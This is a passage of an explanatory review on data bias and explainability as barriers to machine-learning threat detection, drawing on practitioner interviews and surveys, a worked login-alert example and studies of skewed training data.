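# Data bias and explainability as barriers to machine learning in cybersecurity: what practitioners report

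## What machine learning does in threat detection, and what data bias and explainability mean

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Its main use in cybersecurity is detection. A trained model examines records of computer and network activity and picks out events that may be part of an attack. Older tools do this with patterns that people write by hand, and many security teams use both.

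People who work with machine learning models have two persistent complaints about them. One is that the training data does not match the systems the models later run on, so they raise alerts about harmless activity and miss real attacks. The other is that a model raises an alert without giving a reason that the person on duty can check or act on. Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, heard both complaints from security officers at banks. The two problems are usually called "data bias" and "explainability", but each term has several meanings, which are hard to tell apart without knowing what a detector does.

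### One login, from log entry to decision

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate attacks, includes an incident timeline that begins with a sign-in to a company account at 08:41 UTC on 22 July 2024. The sign-in came from a Frankfurt address belonging to an anonymising service, which hides its users' locations.

A sign-in leaves a log entry that typically records the time, account, network address, device and browser, application, authentication method and whether the attempt succeeded. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) list these attributes in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, for a login detector they designed at the bank Wells Fargo. Nobody could read all these entries. Large companies take in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day, according to practitioner reports that Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI-Driven Security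 Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

The security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates alerts, is responsible for watching them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The SOC's most common tool is a security information and event management system (SIEM). *To SOC or not to SOC* (2023), a blog post by David S for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the SIEM takes in logs, correlates them, checks them against rules and puts out alerts for people to sort. Tier 1 analysts sort the alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate those that Tier 1 passes on, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for attackers and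 do the forensic work.

The Frankfurt sign-in set off two alerts. One, of medium severity, was for the anonymising address. The other, of high severity, was for a password spray, an attack in which someone tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft's identity service, which raises alerts of this kind, issues the password-spray alert only after an attacker has found a password that works. The analyst who opens it therefore knows that the password is compromised, but not yet whether the intruder has reached anything.

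An analyst's first decision about an alert, known as triage, is whether to dismiss it, investigate it or pass it on. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers worked regular Tier 1 shifts in a university SOC during a study of about fourteen months. For a typical alert, the analyst looked up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had communicated with it, then found that machine's name in another system and its owner in yet another. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it making judgements. For a sign-in alert, the natural things to look up are the address's reputation, the account's earlier sign-ins and what the account did next.

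In this case, a second anonymised sign-in followed at 09:07. From 09:18, alerts appeared about a new mailbox rule that moved messages into another folder. An alert about suspicious emails from the account followed at 09:38, and one about a suspicious sign-in to the company's SAP business software at 09:46. An analyst who closed the first alert as a false alarm would have had a little over half an hour before signs of trouble appeared elsewhere.

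### Rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors

Software has three different ways to flag that sign-in. Rule-based detection relies on explicit patterns or signatures that people write, such as "raise an alert if the address is on the list of known anonymisers" or "raise an alert after ten failed passwords in five minutes". Rules have the advantage of doing exactly what their authors wrote, but patient attackers can exploit this by trying nine passwords and then waiting.

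A classifier is trained on past events that an analyst or a rule has labelled, for example as "brute force" or "benign". The training program adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The developers then try the model on test data, which are labelled events kept out of training, because a model can score well on events it has seen and fail on new ones.

The model takes in features, which are numbers computed from a log entry and its history. Ghantasala and colleagues use features that capture whether the address or device is new for the user, how the last hour's activity compares with the user's average, and how the user compares with colleagues in the same role. One of their features measures rarity with the formula −ln((n + 1)/(N + K)), where N is the number of the user's sign-ins in the past fortnight, n is the number that share the value being scored,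 and K is the number of different values on record. For a user with 200 sign-ins, 150 of them from Britain, and four countries on record, a British sign-in scores 0.30 and one from a country the user has never signed in from scores 5.3.

An anomaly detector needs no labels. It trains on a stretch of ordinary activity, assuming that nearly all of it is benign, and scores new events by how far they depart from it. One widely used method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random points on random features. Odd events are isolated after fewer splits than typical ones, so they get higher scores. Microsoft's check for unfamiliar sign-in properties compares each sign-in with the user's history, looking for unfamiliar addresses, devices, browsers and locations. It stays off for at least five days for new users because they have no sign-in history yet.

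Someone still has to choose the score above which the system raises an alert. Ghantasala and colleagues base this threshold on how many alerts the team can review. If analysts can review 50 alerts a day and the system scores 50,000 sign-ins a day, the top 0.1 per cent trigger alerts. This is sensible, but a quiet day then produces about as many alerts as a day with several intrusions.

A classifier assigns even an unknown attack to one of the categories in its training labels, unless its designers let it decline to answer. Ghantasala and colleagues added that option, then withheld one category of synthetic activity at a time from training. The classifier declined to label most of the activity in one withheld category but little in the others. An anomaly detector can flag an attack nobody has seen before, but it can also flag a quarter-end rush in the finance department, and the score alone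 does not distinguish the two.

Using machine learning does not by itself make a detector good. The same researchers tested their anomaly detector, for which they had filed a patent application, on 30 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. During that period, a "red team" had broken into accounts as an exercise. The model trained on the preceding fourteen days and then scored 13,102 user-days (one user's activity on one day), 60 of which contained red-team activity. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Two simple baselines did better, the better of them scoring 0.76.

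### Two kinds of error, and a third case

A false positive is a benign event that the detector flags, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. Lowering the alert threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Because the base rate, the share of events that are malicious, is so low, catching each additional attack produces more false positives than most people expect.

Suppose a company has 100,000 sign-ins a day, ten of them malicious. A detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the benign ones, or about 1,000. Analysts then receive about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. The detector classifies 99 per cent of sign-ins correctly, but its precision, the share of its alerts that are real attacks, is under 1 per cent. Ndichu and colleagues trace the formal argument to Axelsson and cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01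 per cent of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

Some alerts fit neither kind of error. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) call them benign triggers in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. The rule correctly matches the activity, but the activity is legitimate. For example, an employee who uses an anonymising service on hotel wi-fi would set off the same medium-severity alert as the Frankfurt intruder. Only local knowledge can distinguish the two, which is a large part of why triage needs people.

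Language models now do some of the work of investigating alerts. In a university security operations centre (SOC), Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that made the usual lookups and drafted a report, and in more than 90 per cent of cases analysts reused its output when they closed the ticket. The analysts were experienced and chose to use the tool, so the figure does not carry over to a team that is required to use it. Tsegai and colleagues let language-model agents decide alone on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. Five common designs each missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts, often because the agent closed the case when a search returned nothing. A sixth design, in which one agent challenges the proposed decision and another rules on it, missed 3.1 per cent. However, all but five of the attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors, so the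 test covers only a small part of what a SOC handles.

### What "bias" means

Security researchers seldom use "bias" as it is used in public debate, to mean that an algorithm treats some group of people unfairly. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 articles on AI and bias. Cybersecurity was one of the least covered of the 18 topics they identified, and they found two meanings of bias within it.

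The more common concern about bias is distortion in the data that makes detection less accurate. For example, a training set may have so few examples of an attack that the model learns to overlook it. Bias also has a neutral technical meaning. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and then adds another number, called the bias, which shifts how readily the unit responds. Training sets this number along with the weights. One article in the topic uses a search procedure modelled on grasshopper swarms to find good values for it. A paper about how to "optimise the biases" of an intrusion detector may therefore be unrelated to skewed data. Fairness and discrimination appeared under a separate theme.

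Jarrahi and colleagues collected only articles with the word "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords. This excluded security papers that describe the same defect only as "class imbalance" or "drift", so the study is better evidence of how researchers use the word than of how much attention they pay to the problem.

The data bias that practitioners complain of is any systematic difference between the training data and the conditions in which the detector is used. For example, a login model trained on office staff in one country is biased in this sense when it is used for a global sales force, even if it treats no one unfairly. This bias can arise in many ways, including through the choice of training examples and through changes over time.

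Unfairness can still arise, most obviously where the monitored "entities" are employees. Companies use insider-risk tools to look for staff who may leak or steal data. *AI-Driven IRM* (2025) lists the logs for one such system, which cover file changes, data transfers, messaging in applications such as Teams, failed logins and logins from inconsistent locations. People who work nights, log in while visiting family abroad, or are the only part-timer in a full-time department look unusual by these measures. If the training data includes few people like them, the model will wrongly flag them more often, and they will have to answer the investigator's questions. An overall error rate does not show this disparity. The two senses of bias overlap here, because the gap in the data that lowers the detector's precision also determines which employees its mistakes affect most.

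### What "explainability" means, and who asks for it

Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a model gave a particular output. People who demand it may want different things. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, and they separate these demands using two distinctions from the research literature.

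An intrinsic explanation comes from a model simple enough to read. A short decision tree might flag a login if the country and device are new and the time is outside the user's usual hours, and anyone can follow the branches. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that nobody can read directly. For the Frankfurt login, it could be a list of the features that raised the score, with the anonymising address at the top, or a set of similar past logins that turned out to be malicious. Because a separate method produces the explanation, it can be wrong about what the model did.

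The second distinction is between local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns one alert. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, for instance that across a month of logins it relies mainly on whether the device is new and hardly at all on the time of day. This distinction is independent of the first, since a small decision tree provides both local and global explanations, and post-hoc methods exist for each. How readable an explanation is also depends on the reader. A manager told Mink and colleagues that when an alert puzzles his staff, they find whoever wrote the signature, even though rules are considered the transparent alternative.

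A Tier 1 analyst has to close or escalate each alert, so she needs a quick explanation of that particular alert. Knowing what happened, to whom, and what to do about it helps her more than knowing how the model calculated its result. Sometimes she gets no explanation for reasons unrelated to the model. Microsoft, for example, shows customers on cheaper licences certain sign-in alerts only as "Additional risk detected" and withholds the details, so the analyst would lack an explanation even if the detector were perfectly explainable.

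Developers want to know whether the model has learned the right thing. A list of influential features helps them, even if it would confuse an analyst, because it can show that the model relies on a quirk of the training data and needs repair. A SOC manager decides whether to buy the tool, how far to trust it and which responses to automate. For those decisions, a general account of where the tool works and fails matters more than the reasons behind any single alert.

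One security officer told Karaosman and colleagues that auditors will not accept a conclusion if the team cannot explain how the system reached it. Another participant complained that nobody tells the staff when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured. Attaching a feature list to each alert would partly meet the auditors' demand, but the staff would still need records of the model's history.

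## What practitioners report in surveys and interviews

Researchers have learned about complaints of data bias and poor explainability mainly by asking security staff, who are hard to recruit and often bound by confidentiality agreements. None of the five main studies had more than 25 participants. With groups this small, the reasons people gave are usually more informative than the percentages.

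### Fourteen answers from banks and other firms

Karaosman and colleagues studied how banks use AI for cyber threat intelligence (CTI), information collected and analysed about attackers, their tools and their methods. In February and March 2025 they interviewed six people, four at banks and two at consultancies that advise banks. They based a questionnaire on themes from the interviews and sent it to the same organisations, where 14 people completed it.

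Six of the 14 respondents (42.9 per cent) rated data problems, including quality and bias, as a major challenge, and five (35.7 per cent) as a significant one. Seven (50.0 per cent) rated trust in AI recommendations as a major challenge, and four (28.6 per cent) as a significant one. Asked about regulators' demands for explainability, 33.3 per cent were very concerned and 58.3 per cent somewhat concerned.

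These figures don't support a ranking of the barriers. Trust leads data by one person in the "major" column, but the two columns together total 11 of 14 for both. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, which estimates the range of true values that fit a small sample, runs from about 52 to 92 per cent for 11 out of 14. Either view could therefore be held by a bare majority of such staff or by nearly all of them. Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample and these 14 people were volunteers.

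The regulation percentages do not match 14 answers, since a third of 14 is 4.67 people. They do match 12 answers, where four people are 33.3 per cent and seven are 58.3 per cent. Two respondents therefore probably skipped the question, although Karaosman and colleagues describe all 14 responses as complete. The number of people who expressed concern is again 11.

Two other figures differ between the paper's abstract and its results. In the abstract, 57.1 per cent of respondents use AI infrequently because of worries about interpretability and assurance, but in the results the same percentage use AI tools every day. The results are more credible here because they include the full set of answers (eight daily, three weekly, two rarely and one never) and the question about frequency did not ask for reasons. The share who had met attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data, is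 28.6 per cent in the abstract and 35.7 per cent in the results. The lower figure may have been taken by mistake from a neighbouring question about the misuse of customer-facing chatbots, where 28.6 per cent had already seen a case.

The contradiction about use affects how to interpret the barriers. If eight of the 14 respondents use AI tools daily, their worries about data and trust have not stopped them from using AI. But those tools may be chatbots rather than machine learning detection, since the questionnaire also listed language models and vendors' AI features.

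Karaosman and colleagues report no results for the two questionnaire statements that directly concern explainability, which are that AI-generated alerts are explainable enough for operational use and that a lack of explainability limits trust. They take the trust figures as a sign that analysts require explanations, but a person can also distrust a tool because it is often wrong. The data figure is just as hard to interpret, because a single rating covers both quality and bias.

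Eight of the 14 respondents worked in finance, three in IT, and one each in energy, education and professional services. Karaosman and colleagues say they use the answers from outside finance only as a check on governance issues, but results given as fractions of 14 must include all respondents. Most respondents were senior. Seven were chief information security officers or information security officers, and none gave their job as analyst. Their reports that people do not trust AI recommendations are therefore largely managers' descriptions of their staff.

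### Rules alongside machine learning

The six interviews are easier to interpret than the percentages. An information security officer at a private bank said the team sometimes tries out anomaly detection tools but has not connected them to its SOC workflow. The leader of a cyber defence team had evaluated vendors' AI products, but the analysts still relied on rules because they could not depend on output without seeing how it was produced. A consultant said clients often get AI modules as part of a larger product and leave many of the functions switched off.

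Mink and colleagues found a similar reliance on rules in a group with more varied jobs. They interviewed 18 practitioners between November 2021 and September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Participants needed at least a year's industry experience with tools that classify security events. Seven were managers, and the rest were engineers, researchers, developers, analysts and one penetration tester, who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Fourteen had worked with machine learning, fourteen with rules and ten with both together.

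Practitioners said they combined rules with machine learning models mainly because each can detect things the other misses. Rules suit behaviour that an expert can describe exactly, such as a known piece of malware or an altered file header. Models can pick up patterns that are hard to write down. One researcher gave the example of a user's habits, such as how often they click and which pages they visit, which could expose an intruder who has logged in with the right password. Another estimated that rules handle more than 90 per cent of detection in industry and models handle the rest.

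Rules are also quicker to repair. An engineer explained that anyone who finds an error in a rule can add another clause to it, whereas correcting a model means collecting many examples of the unusual case and retraining. One manager thought that attackers got round even his best people's rules in 30 to 90 days, while a model lasted 90 to 120 days, or perhaps six months. He saw the real drawback of rules as the "army of analysts" needed to keep rewriting them. Six of the 18 participants said that nobody should use machine learning on its own.

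Mink and colleagues grouped participants' comments about the tools under five properties. The table shows how many people named each property as a factor in choosing a tool, and how many praised or criticised each kind of tool on that property.

| Property | Meaning | Factor in choice | Machine learning: praised / criticised | Rules: praised / criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Classifies events correctly in normal conditions | 10 | 15 / 17 | 9 / 9 |
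| Usability | Is easy to set up, understand and act on | 10 | 4 / 13 | 7 / 2 |
| Efficiency | Saves time, labour, data and computing power | 9 | 6 / 9 | 4 / 3 |
| Adaptability | Adjusts to a new network or new threats | 5 | 6 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Security | Withstands deliberate evasion or tampering | 4 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 5 |

These participants named effectiveness as often as usability, and more of them criticised machine learning for its errors (17) than for being hard to use (13), although security researchers often treat the opacity of models as the chief obstacle to their use. Usability here includes both missing explanations and the difficulty of customising a model, which takes knowledge of both security and machine learning. Still, usability is where machine learning compares worst with rules.

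False positives bothered participants most. A manager said that customers who find a tool's false alarms annoying will "immediately throw it out". Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, partly because another tool might catch them. One developer also argued that rules and models fail equally in this respect, since an attacker has to get in only once.

Participants did not all find rules easier to understand than machine learning models. An engineer said that it is easy to trace an alert to the rule that caused it. A researcher disagreed about debugging, because when someone else wrote the rule, he has to run it on historical data to see whether it raises false alarms, which is also how he checks a model. Thirteen of the 16 participants who used rule-based or machine learning tools had used at least one developed by another organisation, and they could not inspect how it worked,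 whichever method it used.

Habit and infrastructure also lead security teams to use rules instead of machine learning. For *We Really Need the Help of AI*, Slavova and Zhauniarovich (2025) interviewed six security analysts, six data scientists and three leaders in the cybersecurity department of a large international financial company. An informal poll had suggested that staff there made little use of the available AI tools, some of which the department buys and others its own data scientists build. One data scientist said that anyone can write a simple rule in the existing detection system, while machine learning needs a dedicated platform that the department did not have. A leader said that almost every academic paper the team had consulted was useless because the methods were much harder to tune in a large organisation.

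Slavova's (2024) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adoption of AI in Cybersecurity*, almost certainly reports the same interviews as the paper. The three participant groups match in size, the interviews average 45 minutes in both, and each sample includes two analysts who used no AI tools, so the thesis and the paper count as one study.

Practitioners still prefer predictable detection, even with language models available. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were nine security engineers, seven analysts, six managers or chief information security officers and three red-team members. Each listed possible uses for language models, placed them on a grid of impact and feasibility, and charted an ideal workflow. About half imagined a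 model that finds anomalies in logs by itself, but they rated this as hard to achieve, partly because of the volume of logs and partly because a language model may give different answers to the same input. As one red-team member put it, "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms."

Some practitioners have been more positive. Slavova and Zhauniarovich summarise a study by Radebe and colleagues in which 11 professionals in South Africa listed fewer false positives among the benefits of AI tools in large companies. Thurner and colleagues mention earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, whose participants did not see false positives as a main problem but complained that managers cared about metrics while analysts cared about whether the tools were usable.

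### What people mean by a problem with data

The bankers who spoke to Karaosman and colleagues were mostly worried about scattered data. One information security officer said the bank has too many data sources, so a model receives only part of the data and produces noise. Another participant said the data exists but sits in separate legacy systems, and that nobody can run an algorithm on ten different log sources and expect meaningful results.

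At the financial company that Slavova and Zhauniarovich studied, a data scientist said that just obtaining data from systems with different owners was "a gigantic challenge", before even considering its quality. Another said that security has too few labelled examples. A third blamed system designers for creating fields to capture information without thinking about whether anyone will analyse it later.

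Many participants in Mink and colleagues' study had more data than they could handle, whereas academic researchers often worry about having too little. The participants did not know how much to collect, how long or in what form to keep it, or how to tell whether it would be useful to a future model. One manager's organisation took a couple of years to build its collection system. A developer described setting up an anomaly detector with 30 days of normal activity as its baseline, which was longer than his team had thought necessary, but he still suspected it could have been better. Throwing old data away is risky because staff need it to debug models and to compare new alerts with past incidents.

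These people complained about the causes of sampling bias, though none of them used the term. A model trained on logs from four out of ten systems learns what normal activity looks like only on those four. A 30-day baseline may not include the end of a financial quarter or a holiday period. Security staff are more likely to notice missing logs or a badly chosen month than to talk about the resulting statistical fault.

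Two of the studies appear to conflict on bias. In the finance survey, problems with data quality and bias score as highly as trust, but bias was one of the risks that least interested the SOC staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues. The definition used in the interviews may explain the difference. The interviewer showed participants a list of five risks of language models and defined bias as something that "may lead to unfair decisions and prioritizations", which suggests discrimination more than missed attacks. One chief information security officer answered that a technical system is not biased unless someone builds the bias in, and many others also dismissed the risk.

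In their own words, the same participants said a lot about mismatched data. Many complained that general-purpose models give generic answers because the models lack information about the organisation. At one company, a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like an attacker copying data out. A red-team member said SOCs lack the data to adapt a model to their own systems. About half of the participants blamed models' false statements on missing context.

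A few participants recognised the problem as bias. One engineer feared that a model used to prioritise alerts would favour common threats and overlook rare, sophisticated ones, and felt unable to do anything about it because the model's provider controls the training data. Participants had also seen a phishing detection model treat broken English or foreign-language patterns as signs of a malicious message, an error that would most affect honest people writing in a second language.

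### Alerts nobody can explain, and tools nobody uses

In the finance interviews, an information security officer told Karaosman and colleagues that people stop paying attention to a model when it produces alerts they cannot explain. Another participant said the tool soon becomes irrelevant after that, even if it remains installed. A manager in the study by Mink and colleagues compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light" because it alerts him to a problem but he has to spend time finding out what it is. He wanted to know what the problem was and what to do about it. Most participants in that study liked the sample explanations the interviewers showed them but had reservations about whether these would save time.

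At the company that Slavova and Zhauniarovich studied, an analyst recalled being told that a new model was ready, but not why the data scientists had made it or how analysts should work with it. Another analyst said that some models had created a lot of extra work and that the team eventually abandoned them because the results were poor. The data scientists suspected that analysts were afraid to admit they were not using all the models. The department held regular feedback meetings, but analysts hesitated to be frank in a formal setting, and most comments came from the most experienced people.

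Slavova and Zhauniarovich conclude that human resistance and inefficient organisation, rather than technical limitations, explain most of the low use of machine learning. In their interviews, however, these causes overlap. Managers and data scientists described models that teams rejected because they produced too many false positives, and data scientists described missing labels and poor data. An analyst who ignores a model after years of bad results may be judging its quality sensibly. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred the links between causes and effects by logic and have not tested them.

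The two accounts of these interviews also differ on explainability. Slavova's thesis lists eight root causes, including a lack of transparency about models and a lack of effective explanations of their output. The later paper lists seven and includes neither of these. Both lists include analysts' limited understanding of AI, and the paper adds data scientists' limited knowledge of security. Both analyses are reasonable, but the thesis treats poor explanations as a cause in their own right, while the paper attributes difficulty in interpreting output to analysts' limited understanding of AI. A ranking of barriers based on counts of interview themes therefore depends partly on how the researcher grouped the themes.

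The SOC staff in the study by Thurner and colleagues raised explainability themselves when the interviewer asked what would make their ideal workflow difficult. Many wanted a model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could check an assessment. One engineer in a critical environment wanted to be able to ask whether each decision made sense. Thurner and colleagues describe how common a view was in words such as "many" and "a majority", so their findings can't be compared numerically with the percentages from the finance survey.

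This group most feared over-reliance, meaning that analysts would accept a model's answers without checking them and let an attack through. A majority thought that language models should err towards raising too many alarms, whereas false alarms made participants in the study by Mink and colleagues abandon a tool. The difference makes sense because a classifier that feeds a queue of alerts wastes analysts' time when it is wrong, while a language model that sorts the queue can remove a real attack that nobody may look at again.

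These worries did not stop adoption. Many of the 25 participants said that competition and attackers' use of AI left them little choice. One chief information security officer, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, was already using a language-model tool on "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. A barrier that people describe in an interview can therefore be a reason to supervise a tool closely rather than reject it.

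Ease of use may matter less to adoption than the interviews suggest. Slavova and Zhauniarovich summarise a survey by Gonaygunta of IT professionals in banking, who were more inclined to adopt machine learning if they expected it to improve their work and had the resources to support it. The effort they expected it to take had no significant effect. The survey covered one region and measured intentions to adopt, before respondents had to explain a tool's alerts.

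### Threat intelligence staff put privacy first

Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, surveyed 18 people at five organisations who regularly write and share threat intelligence. Eight of them had more than five years' experience. The questionnaire had 11 multiple-choice questions, and respondents could select several answers or write in their own. Respondents' work was still largely manual. Fifteen used scripts to extract data from logs and 13 analysed logs by hand, while five used machine learning and three used language models.

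Seventeen of the 18 participants worried about exposing private information, such as employees' names or internal addresses, when they share reports. Thirteen had trouble finding the relevant events in noisy logs. When asked where AI could help, 15 chose this task, but 16 questioned whether AI could do it reliably. Thirteen named data privacy as an obstacle to using AI in their work. Vasan and colleagues do not single out biased training data or explainability as concerns.

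The researchers then tested three language models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, on this kind of work. They ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and asked the models to pick out the traces the malware had left. The models separated malicious traces from ordinary system activity better than fixed rules did, but they recovered only a fraction of the traces the analysts had labelled. For these models, the results support both the staff who doubted that AI could do the filtering reliably and those who thought it could help.

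### Comparing the studies

| Study | Participants | On data | On explanations and trust | Other leading concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mink and colleagues | 18 interviews, 2021–2022, several countries | Too much to store; uncertain baselines | 13 criticise usability | False positives |
| Slavova and Zhauniarovich; Slavova | 15 interviews, 2024, one financial company | Scattered ownership, few labels, poor quality | Analysts uninformed and unsure how to read output | Work culture, weak feedback, job security |
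| Karaosman and colleagues | 6 interviews and 14 survey answers, 2025, mainly banks and consultancies | 11 of 14 call it a major or significant challenge | 11 of 14 say the same of trust | Regulation, shortage of skilled staff |
| Thurner and colleagues | 25 interviews, 2025–2026, 17 organisations | Missing local context; little interest in "bias" | Many want reasoning and sources | Over-reliance, missed attacks |
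| Vasan and colleagues | 18 survey answers, published 2026, five organisations | 13 struggle with noisy logs | 16 doubt that AI can filter logs reliably | Exposure of private information |

All five groups want help with the volume of events, and all doubt that AI can work unsupervised. All four interview studies also found that a model needs local knowledge it often lacks, such as when the backups run. Participants seldom separated wrong alerts from unexplained ones, probably because an analyst has to investigate an unexplained alert to find out whether it is wrong.

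The findings differ most on regulation. In the finance survey, 11 of the 12 people who seem to have answered the question had some concern about it. In the study by Mink and colleagues, only one of the 18 participants named being able to produce reports for managers and auditors as a factor in choosing a tool. Just three of those 18 worked in finance, and the researchers recruited nobody from the European Economic Area or mainland China because privacy law there made consent more complicated. The interviews by Thurner and colleagues suggest that location matters, since the American participants were much less worried about the law than the Europeans, who disagreed among themselves about whether any rules applied. The evidence of concern about regulation is therefore strongest for European banks, and it may not apply to SOCs in general.

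Recruitment also affects the other results. Mink and colleagues recruited ten of their 18 participants on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and paid each participant 40 dollars. Thurner and colleagues advertised their study as one about language models and turned away three volunteers who had never used them, so the study left out people who had avoided the technology altogether. At the financial company, two-thirds of the interviewees worked in detection and response, the area where the department had used AI the longest. Karaosman and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for the finance survey may have been unusually interested in AI.

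The wording of the questions matters as much. Someone who cares about explainability may not mention it in an open interview, while someone who has never thought about it may tick it on a questionnaire. The ten people who told Mink and colleagues that usability affected their choice are therefore not comparable with the 11 who rated trust as a challenge on a questionnaire. Several barrier questions in the finance survey were statements, for example that regulatory compliance limits the use of AI in cybersecurity, and people tend to agree with statements that researchers offer them. The questions also came from the earlier interviews at the same organisations, so the survey only weakly confirms what the interviewees said. Vasan and colleagues let respondents write in their own answers, but the option about unreliable filtering included examples of what could go wrong, which may have made respondents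 more likely to choose it.

Opinions about language models also go out of date quickly. Thurner and colleagues conducted their interviews over 15 months, and someone who called the models too generic in early 2025 was judging different software from someone interviewed in April 2026. The complaints about scattered logs and missing labels should stay relevant longer, because improving the model does not by itself collect the logs or labels.

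These studies all rely on people's accounts of their own work, which can differ from what they do. In the study by Thurner and colleagues, nearly all the participants recommended connecting language models to an organisation's own documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing it. Nineteen reported using commercial cloud services for language models, although almost all had said that running the models on the organisation's own machines would easily solve the problem of leaked data. Records of use avoid this problem. Thurner and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues, who analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC put to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding what they were looking at, and seldom asked the model to make a high-stakes decision. Such records don't show why analysts didn't use other tools, which researchers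 can learn only by asking them.

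## How skewed training data misleads a detector

A classifier learns whatever best separates the examples labelled "attack" from those labelled "benign". If the two groups also differ for some other reason, such as coming from different networks, the model may learn that difference instead. Its test scores will still be excellent if the test data has the same difference, so the fault appears only when the detector runs on a real network.

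The missing logs and badly chosen baselines that practitioners describe are two ways skewed training data can mislead a detector. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), a widely cited paper that appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022, lists others among ten pitfalls in security research that uses machine learning. Most of the ten concern the data or the way researchers test.

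### Examples from the wrong places

Sampling bias arises when the collected examples do not represent the real mix of activity. Arp and colleagues demonstrated it with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources, including the Google Play store and several Chinese app markets. An app drawn at random has about an 80 per cent chance of coming from Google Play. Among apps that at least ten antivirus scanners flag as malware, the chance of drawing one from a Chinese market is about 70 per cent. A researcher can easily end up with benign apps from one market and malware from others.

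To measure the effect, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. One also included 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, and the other included 1,000 from Google Play. They then trained a linear classifier on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs. Recall in the table is the share of malicious apps that the classifier caught.

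| Features | Measure | Malware from Chinese markets | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| Drebin | Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| Drebin | Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 |
| Opseqs | Accuracy | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Opseqs | Precision | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Opseqs | Recall | 0.883 | 0.734 |

With Drebin's features, the classifier missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps in the first dataset and 154 in the second. Accuracy hardly changed, because ten of every eleven apps were benign and a program that approved everything would score 0.909. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Detection may also have dropped partly because malware that got past Google's checks is harder to recognise. Only the second dataset's lower scores are relevant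 to a company that wants to screen apps from Google Play.

Network researchers can rarely record real attacks, so they often stage them in a laboratory, where an attack may look nothing like one on a busy network. Arp and colleagues re-examined a recording that came with Kitsune, an anomaly detector made of neural networks. The recording covers 119 minutes on a Wi-Fi network of three PCs and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai malware starts to spread. After 74 minutes, the malicious traffic surges and the benign traffic seems to stop.

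Kitsune computes 115 features for every packet and feeds them through 13 small neural networks. Arp and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that counted the packets in each ten-second window and flagged any window far outside the range of clean traffic. With the threshold set so that one benign packet in 1,000 raised an alarm, the counting method caught 99.6 per cent of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2 per cent. They do not recommend counting packets to detect Mirai, since on a real network the infection would account for a tiny part of the traffic and barely change the count. The recorded traffic is too easy a test to show whether Kitsune's performance justifies its complexity.

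A detector that does well on one staged network often does badly on another. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found that classifiers trained on one public dataset performed poorly even on a closely related one. Campos also cites work by Verkerken and colleagues, in which four anomaly detection methods did well within each of two datasets from the same Canadian institute but lost performance when moved from one to the other. The review *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) links flaws in most widely used intrusion benchmarks to poor results in operation. A SOC that buys a detector trained on other companies' traffic risks the same loss, usually without a labelled test set that would reveal it.

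### Wrong labels, and labels that change

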